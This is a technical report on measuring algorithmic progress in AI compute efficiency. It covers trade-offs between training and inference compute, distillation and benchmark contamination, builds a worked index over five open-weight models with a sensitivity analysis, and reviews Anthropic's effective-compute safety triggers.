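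Suppose an old model took 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 10^12 FLOP per answer. A new model with the same score took 10^24 FLOP to train but uses 10^13 FLOP per answer, because it reasons for longer. Neither was trained with the help of other models. A training-only index would show a 10-fold gain.

| Answers over the model's life | Old model, total FLOP | New model, total FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
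| 10^6 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 10 |
| 10^11 | 1.01 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^24 | about 5 |
| 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | none |
| 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 | a loss of about 5 times |

The weights on training and inference therefore depend on how much people use the model. The larger volumes in the table are plausible. In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. At 360 tokens per answer, that would be 10^11 answers a year.

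The fivefold loss in the last row comes from comparing two models rather than the best choices available in each period. A developer who expects 10^13 answers can still use the old recipe, so the least total compute hasn't risen and the gain is 1. There may also have been no progress in the other rows. If the old methods could already have produced a model with the new one's low training compute and long answers, the developer has only substituted inference compute for training compute, and the least total compute is the same in both periods at every volume of answers. Telling progress from substitution requires knowing the whole range of combinations available in each period, but a pair of released models shows only one combination from each.

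### Trading training for inference

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson surveyed ways to make this trade. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how large a trade each technique allows. The table converts these estimates into factors.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest opposite change in inference compute |
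|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16 times | 5 times |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40 times | 40 times |
| Removing parameters from a trained model | about 10 times | about 10 times |
| Producing many answers, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Producing many answers, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times |

As a rule of thumb, each technique for trading training compute against inference compute is expected to reduce one by about a factor of 10 and increase the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that 10 times more inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times more training compute. Both estimates rest on studies that predate reasoning models.

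Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for the same trade in recent models. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but these token counts differ by a factor of only about 14.

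The comparison also counts tokens rather than compute. If the models followed Chinchilla scaling, the ones with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters and use about a third as much compute per token, so their inference compute would be only 4 to 5 times higher. The comparison also pools models from different years, so some of the apparent substitution may be progress. An exchange rate anywhere between 4 and 25 seems compatible with this evidence.

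The trade between training and inference compute also has limits. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at every inference budget. If training compute is plotted on one axis and inference compute on the other, the combinations that give the same score form a rough L. Developers can trade one for the other near the corner, but along either arm a huge increase in one saves almost none of the other. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* finds that the range where the trade works often spans a few orders of magnitude.

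The exchange rate also differs between tasks. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, having used about nine times more compute to train the second. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer conversations and software tool use, the smaller model gained more per token. Extra reasoning seems to replace training better on easier tasks, though two models from one developer are weak evidence for a general rule.

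### Two substitutions in opposite directions

Reasoning models move compute from training to inference. On three science and mathematics benchmarks, a model without reasoning would need about 10 times more training compute to match one with it, according to a figure that Ruiloba Portilla cites. A training-only index counts this entire gain as algorithmic progress. Part of the gain is algorithmic, since older models could write long answers without benefiting much from them, but the rest comes from the extra inference compute used on every question.

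Developers who train small models on far more text move compute the other way, from inference to training. The Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. Based on a rough estimate of 14 trillion training tokens, gpt-oss-20b was trained on almost 4,000 per active parameter. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking relative to their Chinchilla size by about 42% a year. By Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, training a smaller model to the same performance can take up to 16 times more training compute, so an index that counts only training compute could make an efficient recipe look up to 16 times worse than it is.

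The two errors needn't cancel. One model can have both features, and the balance changes whenever demand or chip prices change.

In principle, the minimum total compute is predictable. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer who spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If using 10 times more compute for training lets the developer use 10 times less for inference, they can spend 10 on each and cut the total from 101 to 20. More generally, if cutting training compute by 1% requires a% more inference compute, the total is lowest when training compute is a times inference compute, because a small shift between the two then adds as much compute as it removes. With the exchange rates of 4 and 25 above, a is 0.6 and 1.4, so training should take between 38% and 58% of the total.

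Actual compute allocations are hard to compare with this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final training took less than a quarter of the total. OpenAI may have underestimated demand or used up the easy ways to reduce inference compute. An index maker also has to decide whether to count experiments in T. Leaving them out favors a developer who runs many small experiments to find an efficient final recipe.

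The extra inference is often temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that. The token count fell more than eightfold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token was more expensive. Since the cost of substitution can change this much in eight months, an index can't keep using one year's exchange rate between inputs.

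### Teachers and synthetic data

A developer can also save training compute by using a model that already exists. DistilBERT, a student model trained to imitate BERT, took 3% of BERT's training compute, which seems to be a 33-fold gain if one ignores the 3% of capability it lost. The size of the gain depends on how much of BERT's own training compute is counted toward DistilBERT. If all of it is counted, the total is 103% and there is no gain. If ten students share it equally, each uses 13% and the gain is about 8-fold. With a hundred students, each uses 4% and the gain is 25-fold.

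The right share depends on the purpose. A company that already owns the teacher only has to train the student, so 3% is the true share of additional compute it needs. A country starting with no models and no access to anyone else's would have to train both. A regulator who wants to know how soon small groups could match a published model should leave the teacher out, provided those groups can get its weights or answers. An economist who wants to know how much compute society used to create the ability should count the teacher once across all its students.

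Generating the training text can take more compute than training the student on it. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on those tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. An index that counts only the student's training run omits more than three-quarters of the compute, even before adding a share of the teacher's own training.

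Training and inference compute can't always be separated. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes inference compute used to answer outside users from inference compute used inside the laboratory as part of a more complex training programme. In the second case, a model could reason at length to produce good examples, and a successor of the same size could learn from them to give equally good answers with less reasoning. Repeating this would raise capability from one generation to the next, but much of the compute would be recorded as inference. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for such a loop are in place, including cheap small models, but can't tell from public data whether any laboratory runs one.

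Human work can replace compute too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on. There is no natural way to convert an hour of an expert's time into FLOP, so even M, which counts the compute of every model involved, will show progress when a company hires more people to write training examples. Only an index measured in money can add human work and compute together, but it would also change with wages and chip prices.

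### Reinforcement learning's hidden share

Reinforcement learning belongs in T, but many compute estimates cover only the initial training on text. The omission mattered little while reinforcement learning used little compute, and Epoch AI thinks it was still a small part of total training compute for OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. Developers have since used it for many more kinds of task, but they publish too little about its compute for outsiders to estimate a trend.

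Omitting some of the training compute distorts a growth rate if the omitted share rises, but not if it stays constant. If reinforcement learning goes from 5% to 50% of training compute, the total goes from 1.05 to 2 times the compute used for initial training. An index that counts only initial training then overstates the gain by a factor of 1.9. Over two years, this adds nearly 40% a year to measured progress.

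Reinforcement learning also changes how much inference a model can use. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed its score on AIME rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. Since the second slope is about half as steep, Ord inferred that matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take 100², or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, that the chart has few points, and that in another study a newer training method gave more than twice the slope of an older one. These objections to the figure of 10,000 seem right. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, so some of the compute needed for those gains is used only when people run the model.

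### Improving what the index measures

Substitution also affects the output side. AI developers know which benchmarks make up most capability scales. They can choose training data that resembles the benchmark questions, and the index can then rise faster than general ability. Similarly, if shops knew which products the price statistician checked, they could cut those prices and raise others, and the price index would fall without making anyone better off.

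Epoch AI warns about MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, because developers have trained many models on mathematical content that may overlap with it. Distillation may make the problem worse. In its essay on inference costs, Epoch AI notes that distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the fast fall in the cost of a given score may partly reflect the use of benchmarks as the measure.

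The *Rosetta Stone* paper found a small, statistically insignificant advantage of 0.12 units on benchmarks that leading laboratories report. At the paper's average slope, k = 0.168, this is equivalent to exp(0.12/0.168) ≈ 2 times as much compute. The comparison doesn't show when the gap arose. It would have doubled the measured gain if it had opened within a single year, but it wouldn't have affected the growth rate if it had always existed.

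Keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly would limit this substitution but weaken the links between old and new models. An index maker could also publish a second series from benchmarks that developers don't advertise. If the two series diverge, the gap between them is an estimate of the bias.

### What a FLOP delivers

Hardware creates a similar problem, because chips with the same arithmetic speed can do different amounts of useful work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP per second. Jason Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor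 of 2.6. Each unit of raw capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Agents do long tasks in many steps, and at each step they refer back to a long record of their earlier work. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis explains that this strains memory, which has to hold intermediate results from the earlier text, and that the system often has to move those results between machines. Chips do no arithmetic while they wait for data, and newer systems with more memory and faster links wait less, so their advantage for agents is larger than their advantage in FLOP per second.

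The number of operations behind a token still depends on the model, not the chip. But outsiders rarely observe operations, so they usually estimate them by multiplying chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed rate of use. If an index maker did this for the world's inference and held the assumed rate constant, estimated compute would rise 2.6-fold while agent work rose 4.6-fold. The index maker would then attribute the 1.8-fold difference to algorithms, although it came from better hardware.

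Training on text keeps chips busier with arithmetic than inference does, so the error there is probably smaller. Reinforcement learning differs because the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, as it does for users. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the training budget, estimates of training compute will depend more on how well chips handle inference.

A bare FLOP count also gives equal weight to operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, although a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the cost of training without reducing the count, so an index in FLOP would not capture the improvement in method. The index should therefore specify the number format, or convert every run to one format at a published rate.

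### Total compute, a surface, or two indices

The most complete remedy is to count all the inputs. A superlative formula could correct the beef-and-chicken index because the statistician knew the quantities of both. For AI, the index maker would need training compute, inference per answer, the number of answers, and each teacher's contribution, and companies publish almost none of this. To measure total compute, the index maker must also decide whose use to count. An attacker who needs a million answers is in the first row of the earlier table, where training dominates and the gain is 10, while a company with a billion users is much further down. Training compute alone is therefore a reasonable measure of who could afford to build a dangerous model, but a poor one for national statistics.

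If the index is a surface, its maker doesn't have to choose a volume of use. For each performance level, the index maker would plot the combinations of training and inference compute that reach it, once for each period. If the new curve lies below the old one everywhere, there has been progress at any volume of use. If the curves cross, whether there has been progress depends on the volume, and readers can apply their own. The main obstacle is a lack of data. Ruiloba Portilla could trace the L-shaped curves only roughly, even after pooling models from all periods, and dividing those models by year would leave many cells empty. Developers could cheaply fill the gaps in inference compute by testing each model at several reasoning budgets.

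Separate training and inference indices would be easier to publish, but substitution between training and inference compute could bias each one, and readers would need the other index to detect it. In the worked case, the training index shows a 10-fold gain and the inference index shows a 10-fold loss. Both indices could also show gains that no model offers at any one setting. If the training index used gpt-oss-20b's mathematics score at high reasoning effort and the inference index used its inference compute at low effort, together they would describe a model that scores well with little inference compute, which gpt-oss-20b doesn't do at any single setting.

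An inference index would also be noisy. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running Artificial Analysis's set of benchmarks at a fixed score falls by a median factor of 73 a year. A weighted average of the same trends gives a factor of 32,000, but this average drops to 27 without one threshold, whose trend starts with the expensive o1.

The most practical choice is probably a training index with a fixed limit on inference compute per answer. With a limit of 10^12 FLOP, the new model in the worked case would have to answer with a tenth of its usual reasoning. If it then scored below the old model, it would not count as a 10-fold gain. A second series with a higher limit, such as 10^15 FLOP, would show what the same training compute can achieve with long answers. Both series should have versions with and without the teacher's compute, wherever developers disclose it.

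## A worked index from public data

The index below follows five open-weight models from July 2023 to April 2026 and shows how much these choices matter. The scores and most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI, but the arithmetic is this report's own. Five models are too few for an official series, but a reader can check every step with a calculator.

### The choices, in order

The index measures how much less training compute the developers of leading open-weight models need over time to reach a given capability. It does not measure progress at the frontier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest of the five models, came out a day after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and scores 12 points lower on the ECI. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. If they do this more now than they used to, the index overstates their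 progress.

**Capability scale.** The scores are ECI values as of 1 September 2026. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really equivalent to going from 85 to 100. An index with one constant slope requires the scale to be at least roughly linear.

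**Performance level.** Ideally, the index would compare models at a level they have all reached, but these five score between 114 and 149, so it has to use a slope to move each recipe up or down to a common level. That level could be the first model's, the last model's, or one that changes with each link.

**Compute.** The index counts each model's own training compute and leaves out inference and any teacher model. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the listed figures include pretraining, while fine-tuning has its own column. It also warns against using compute figures that Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores to study how scores depend on compute. In one of Epoch AI's own tests, this method estimated DeepSeek-V2's training compute at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method gave an efficient model the compute that an ordinary one would have needed, which removes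 the efficiency gain an index is supposed to measure.

The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's active parameters at 49 billion, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* puts its training data at more than 32 trillion tokens. The usual formula, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, gives 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining alone.

**Dates, errors and revisions.** Each link runs from one release date to the next. The central estimate treats scores and compute as exact, and errors are then added one at a time. All figures stay at the versions used here until a scheduled revision.

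| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 113.6 (106.0–117.5) |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 (124.7–130.8) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.7 (135.9–143.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) |

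Epoch AI grades its compute figures for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b as "Confident", which means the 90% interval extends a factor of 3 either way. That interval seems wide for models whose developers published so much, but errors of a factor of two are realistic. For example, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, OpenAI's 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b would come to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 4.9 × 10^24.

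### Estimating the slope

The index uses the equation capability = k ln(compute) + b, with k in ECI points, and takes k from Meta's model families. Regressing the ECI scores from Epoch AI on the logarithm of the compute figures from Epoch AI gives these slopes:

| Family | Models | k |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 4.0 |

The central value is the average, 5.0. The average slope that Ho and colleagues found on their original scale would be about 4.0 in ECI points.

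None of these families is recent. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are, but the pair is too uncertain to use. The models, trained with 0.55 × 10^24 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, differ by only 3.9 points, which implies a k of 1.8. With that slope, the five-model index would show a gain of tens of millions of times. But the 90% interval for the smaller model's score runs from 127.5 to 139.4, so k could be anywhere from 0.6 to 6, even if the larger model's score were exact.

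### The gain in each link

The natural log of the gain between two models is the difference in their scores divided by k, minus the log of the ratio of their compute. From Llama 2-70B to Llama 3.1-405B, the score rises by 15.4 points, which gives 3.08 when divided by a k of 5. Compute rises 47-fold, and the log of 47 is 3.85. The log of the gain is therefore −0.77, so the gain is a factor of 0.46, which is a decline.

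| Link | Rise in ECI | Change in compute | Gain at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B to Llama 3.1-405B | 15.4 | × 47 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1-405B to DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2 | ÷ 11 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to gpt-oss-120b | 7.6 | × 1.4 | 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.6 | × 1.9 | 2.9 |

The four gains multiply to a factor of 108 over 2.8 years, or 5.4 times a year. This annual rate is close to several of the published rates, but those rates are based on some of the same compute data and the same Llama families.

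Meta's methods probably did not become half as good in a year. With a k of 4.0, the slope of Meta's newer family, the first link would show a gain of exactly 1. Llama 3.1-405B may also have been inefficient for its time. An index of the least compute needed would skip that model and link Llama 2-70B directly to DeepSeek-V3, but the total would still be 108.

The second link is the most secure in that its minimum gain doesn't depend on k. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1-405B with an eleventh of the compute, so if the scores are right, the gain is at least 11. But the link spans only five months, and its gain would annualise to about 2,000 times, so it makes sense to annualise only the whole series.

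The third link probably measures mainly the arrival of reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came out in January 2025 with a score of 139.7 and a listed compute of 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss-120b, seven months later, the gain is a factor of 0.99. Essentially all of the link's 3.2-fold gain therefore came within a month of DeepSeek-V3's release, and some of it came from longer answers, which the index doesn't count as compute.

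### Three bases, one slope or two

With a single k, the scaling curves are parallel, so the index is 108 whether the standard is the first model's level, the last model's level, or a chain of links.

Suppose that k was 5.6 for Llama 2-70B and 4.0 for every later model, as Meta's two families suggest. Comparing the first and last recipes at Llama 2-70B's level requires scaling DeepSeek-V4-Pro down, using its slope of 4.0. Comparing them at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's level requires scaling Llama 2-70B up, using its slope of 5.6. The chained version takes the geometric mean of the two calculations in each link. The table shows the gain over Llama 2-70B.

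| Model | One slope, any base | First model's level | Last model's level | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 32 | 2.5 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 145 | 11 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 108 | 640 | 50 | 370 |

The same five models give a gain of 50, 370 or 640, depending only on the base. Both direct comparisons extrapolate very far. The figure of 640 assumes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's recipe could match Llama 2-70B with 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the figure of 50 assumes that Llama 2's recipe would keep improving at the same rate up to nearly 600 times its actual compute. The chained figure of 370 avoids such long extrapolations but doesn't describe the gain at any one level.

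The direction of the disagreement is also suspect, because a falling slope means newer methods help less at higher levels, whereas the largest gains in controlled experiments grew with scale. If k had risen from 4.0 to 5.6 instead, the figures of 640 and 50 would swap. Uneven spacing of the ECI or ordinary error in three or four scores could produce either pattern.

### How far the result moves

The next table goes back to a constant slope and changes one thing at a time.

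| Change | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 5.4 |
| k of 4.0 | 640 | 10 |
| k of 5.6 | 50 | 4.1 |
| Llama 2-70B took twice the listed compute | 220 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2-70B took half the listed compute | 54 | 4.2 |
| Llama 2-70B's score at the bottom of its interval | 490 | 9.4 |
| Llama 2-70B's score at the top of its interval | 49 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score at either end of its interval | 76 or 160 | 4.8 or 6.3 |
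| Llama 2-70B removed | 230 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro removed | 37 | 5.9 |
| Any other model removed | 108 | 5.4 |

Doubling DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute halves the gain, the opposite of the effect of doubling Llama 2-70B's. An error in the compute of any of the three middle models raises one link and lowers the other by the same factor. If DeepSeek-V3 took twice the listed compute, the second link would fall from 26 to 13, the third would rise from 3.2 to 6.3, and the total would stay at 108. With two slopes, the middle models slightly affect the result, and removing Llama 3.1-405B lowers the chained gain from 370 to 320.

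Errors in compute estimates can also affect the index through k. Epoch AI lists 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest Llama 3.1 model but 7.2 × 10^23 for the Llama 3 model of the same size. Using the lower figure for both would reduce the Llama 3.1 slope from 4.0 to 3.5 and raise the five-model gain to almost 150.

The choice of the first model matters even more. Removing Llama 2-70B raises the annual rate from 5.4 to 22, because the series then starts with a model that used a great deal of compute for its score. Falcon-180B and Qwen-14B, both released in September 2023, scored within two points of Llama 2-70B, but Falcon-180B took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Qwen-14B only 2.5 × 10^23. Replacing Llama 2-70B with Falcon-180B gives a total gain of 730-fold, or 12-fold a year, while replacing it with Qwen-14B gives 40-fold, or 4.2-fold a year. An index of the least compute needed to reach a given score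 should start with Qwen-14B or a more efficient model.

At the other end, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a rival hardly changes the rate. *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens of pretraining data. That makes 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. With a score of 146.2, the gain is 81-fold, or 5.5 times a year.

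Updates to the same model are harder to handle. DeepSeek released a new version of DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025 that scored 4 points higher, and Epoch AI lists the same compute for both versions. At a k of 5, the update counts as a 2.2-fold gain. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 5.9 points higher than the April one. If it uses the same pretrained model, as seems likely, using it instead would raise the total from 108 to 350. Some of that improvement surely took extra training compute that nobody outside DeepSeek can count. An index needs a fixed rule about versions, such as always using the first release, because the choice of version could otherwise determine the result.

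### A range to publish

We combine the errors in k (4.0 to 5.6), in the compute of the first and last models (a factor of two), and in those two models' scores (their 90% intervals) by adding their squares in logarithms, assuming the errors are independent. The total gain is 108-fold, with a range of 24 to 1,400. The gain per year is 5.4-fold, with a range of 3 to 14.

Among these models, the compute needed for a given ECI score probably fell by about 3 to 14 times a year. This is not a 90% interval, because the range for k is only the spread of three model families from one company. It also leaves out the choice of models, which can push the rate to 22, and a different starting model could put the rate outside the range.

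Statistical agencies label numbers this uncertain. Britain's Office for National Statistics, for example, uses "official statistics in development" (formerly "experimental statistics") for new series whose methods are still being tested. A compute index should carry a similar label for years.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes preliminary figures for its chained consumer price index and revises them on a schedule over about a year, because the spending data it needs arrive late. It doesn't normally revise its main consumer price index. The chained index is the better model for compute, since developers often disclose training details late or never, and outsiders' estimates can change a lot. Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5's training compute as 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in one dataset and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in another.

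Revisions to the capability scale can matter as much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an earlier version of the ECI, whose newest models came out in December 2025. Llama 2-70B scored 113.6 in both that version and the September one, but the smallest Llama 2 model scored 94.5 in the earlier version instead of 98.4. The Llama 2 slope was therefore 7.1 instead of 5.6, and the average slope of the three families was 5.9 instead of 5.0. Although the models themselves did not change, the gain from Llama 2-70B to gpt-oss-120b is 14-fold (3.6-fold a year) on the earlier version and 37-fold (5.9-fold a year) on the September version.

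A sensible rule would be to recalculate the whole series once a year from a saved copy of the ECI and the compute data, keep every earlier edition available, and publish a table that separates changes due to new scores from changes due to new compute estimates. If the method changes, the publisher should run the old and new versions side by side for at least a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes standard errors for its price index. The counterpart for a compute index would be a sensitivity table like the one above, with the same rows in every edition so that the publisher can't drop a row because its result is unfavorable.

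### Which data would narrow the range

The range for the total gain, 24–1,400, is wide mostly because k and Llama 2-70B's score are uncertain. If both were known exactly, the range would shrink to about 38–310. Exact compute figures for the first and last models would narrow it only to about 34–1,200.

Because Llama 2-70B's weights are public, anyone can estimate its score more accurately by running the model on more benchmarks of suitable difficulty, along with the smaller Llama models that help determine k. This would cost very little compared with training a model.

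Finding the slope for recent methods is harder. Developers normally train a series of small models before a large one, so DeepSeek probably has a scaling curve for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's recipe. Even one more point on that curve would help. Suppose DeepSeek trained a small model on the same recipe with 10^22 FLOP, about a thousandth of the full model's compute. The equation predicts a score of 122 if k is 4.0, 115 if it is 5.0 and 111 if it is 5.6. These scores differ enough that thorough testing could distinguish a k of 4.0 from one of 5.6. The small model would also score close to Llama 2-70B, so the first-base comparison would need hardly any extrapolation. It would need the same kind of post-training as the full model, but reasoning training may not work well in so small a model, so DeepSeek could publish scores with and without it.

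Developers should also publish how much compute they use for pretraining, reinforcement learning, other fine-tuning, and generating training text. Outsiders have to reconstruct even the broadest split. To compare final training runs with all research spending at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI had to match each company's reported compute spending to the models it released a quarter later. For the index above, a breakdown by stage would show how much of the gain between versions of DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro came from additional training.

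Compute by stage still wouldn't show how much a model gained from training on another developer's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, on admittedly patchy evidence, that training on a stronger model's output could cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks. Relatively little text may be enough, since about 4 billion tokens can transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to another model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's output. If such training had saved two-thirds of the compute that DeepSeek-V4-Pro would otherwise have needed, its own methods would account for a gain of 36 instead of 108. To calculate the version of the index that excludes help from a teacher model, developers would therefore have to disclose which outside models supplied training text and how many tokens each supplied.

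## How laws and company policies use compute

In 2023, two AI companies wrote effective compute into their safety rules, although nobody had a settled way to measure it. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have set their thresholds in raw FLOP instead.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for deciding when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it was the first AI company to publish such a framework. Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also committed to testing them every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

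The factor of 4 was part of a safety margin. Anthropic aimed to design tests that gave a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of 6 below the dangerous level. If a model narrowly avoided the warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

Version 1.0 defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning. It suggested measuring this by how capabilities grow with scale, using loss on a test set, for example. But loss on ordinary text shows little about the benefits of fine-tuning, so the example covered only part of the definition.

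Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, now required a full assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic set the second condition by time because it had no metric for such improvements. The changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 list no change to this rule.

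According to a footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective compute has risen K-fold if a new pretrained model performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline model would have with K times its training compute. Anthropic planned to track this on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

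Anthropic's index had a moving base, since it compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed. It therefore only had to extend its own scaling curve by a factor of about 4, which is far easier than estimating how much compute the methods of 2020 would need to match today's models. But the footnote gives no weights for the datasets, and an outsider could not have repeated the calculation.

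### Why the rule changed and then disappeared

In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late and that it extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It also admits that the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic couldn't confidently predict such a margin with its techniques, so it dropped the figure in version 2.0 of the policy.

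Critics also found the new rule loosely worded. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a model had met either condition, and said a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months would be better.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already covered, without defining that phrase numerically. The July 2026 text, version 3.4, keeps this arrangement.

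In the changelog, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no separate reason for dropping the trigger. One likely reason is that it belonged to a procedure Anthropic abandoned. Under the old policy, a fourfold rise led to an assessment whose result could oblige the company to pause development. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to declare models below the danger thresholds. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

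At the usual pace of progress, the switch to a calendar may make little difference. Version 2.2 puts growth at 4.2 times a year for frontier training compute and 2.8 times for algorithms. Together, these rates raise effective compute fourfold in just under seven months, so the six-month limit would usually have been reached first. If the log rate of progress doubled, however, the fourfold rule would require tests about every three and a half months. The calendar interval would stay the same, so much would then depend on how Anthropic interprets "significantly more capable".

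### A trigger for faster progress

Anthropic also used effective compute to define a dangerous capability in version 2.2 of its policy. The threshold was the ability of AI to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, meaning two years of average progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grows about 35 times a year on average, by multiplying 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for algorithms and an informal estimate of 3 for post-training. Over two years, that is roughly 1,000 times.

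The figure of 2.8 comes from the 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, which gave a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.3. With those limits, the threshold in Anthropic's calculation could be anywhere from 500 to 6,300 instead of about 1,000, before allowing for error in the other two factors.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead sets the threshold at double the previous rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", if AI's contribution to research is a plausible cause. Effective compute now appears only in a footnote, as an example of what doubling means. If effective compute normally grew 9-fold a year, double the rate would be 81-fold a year.

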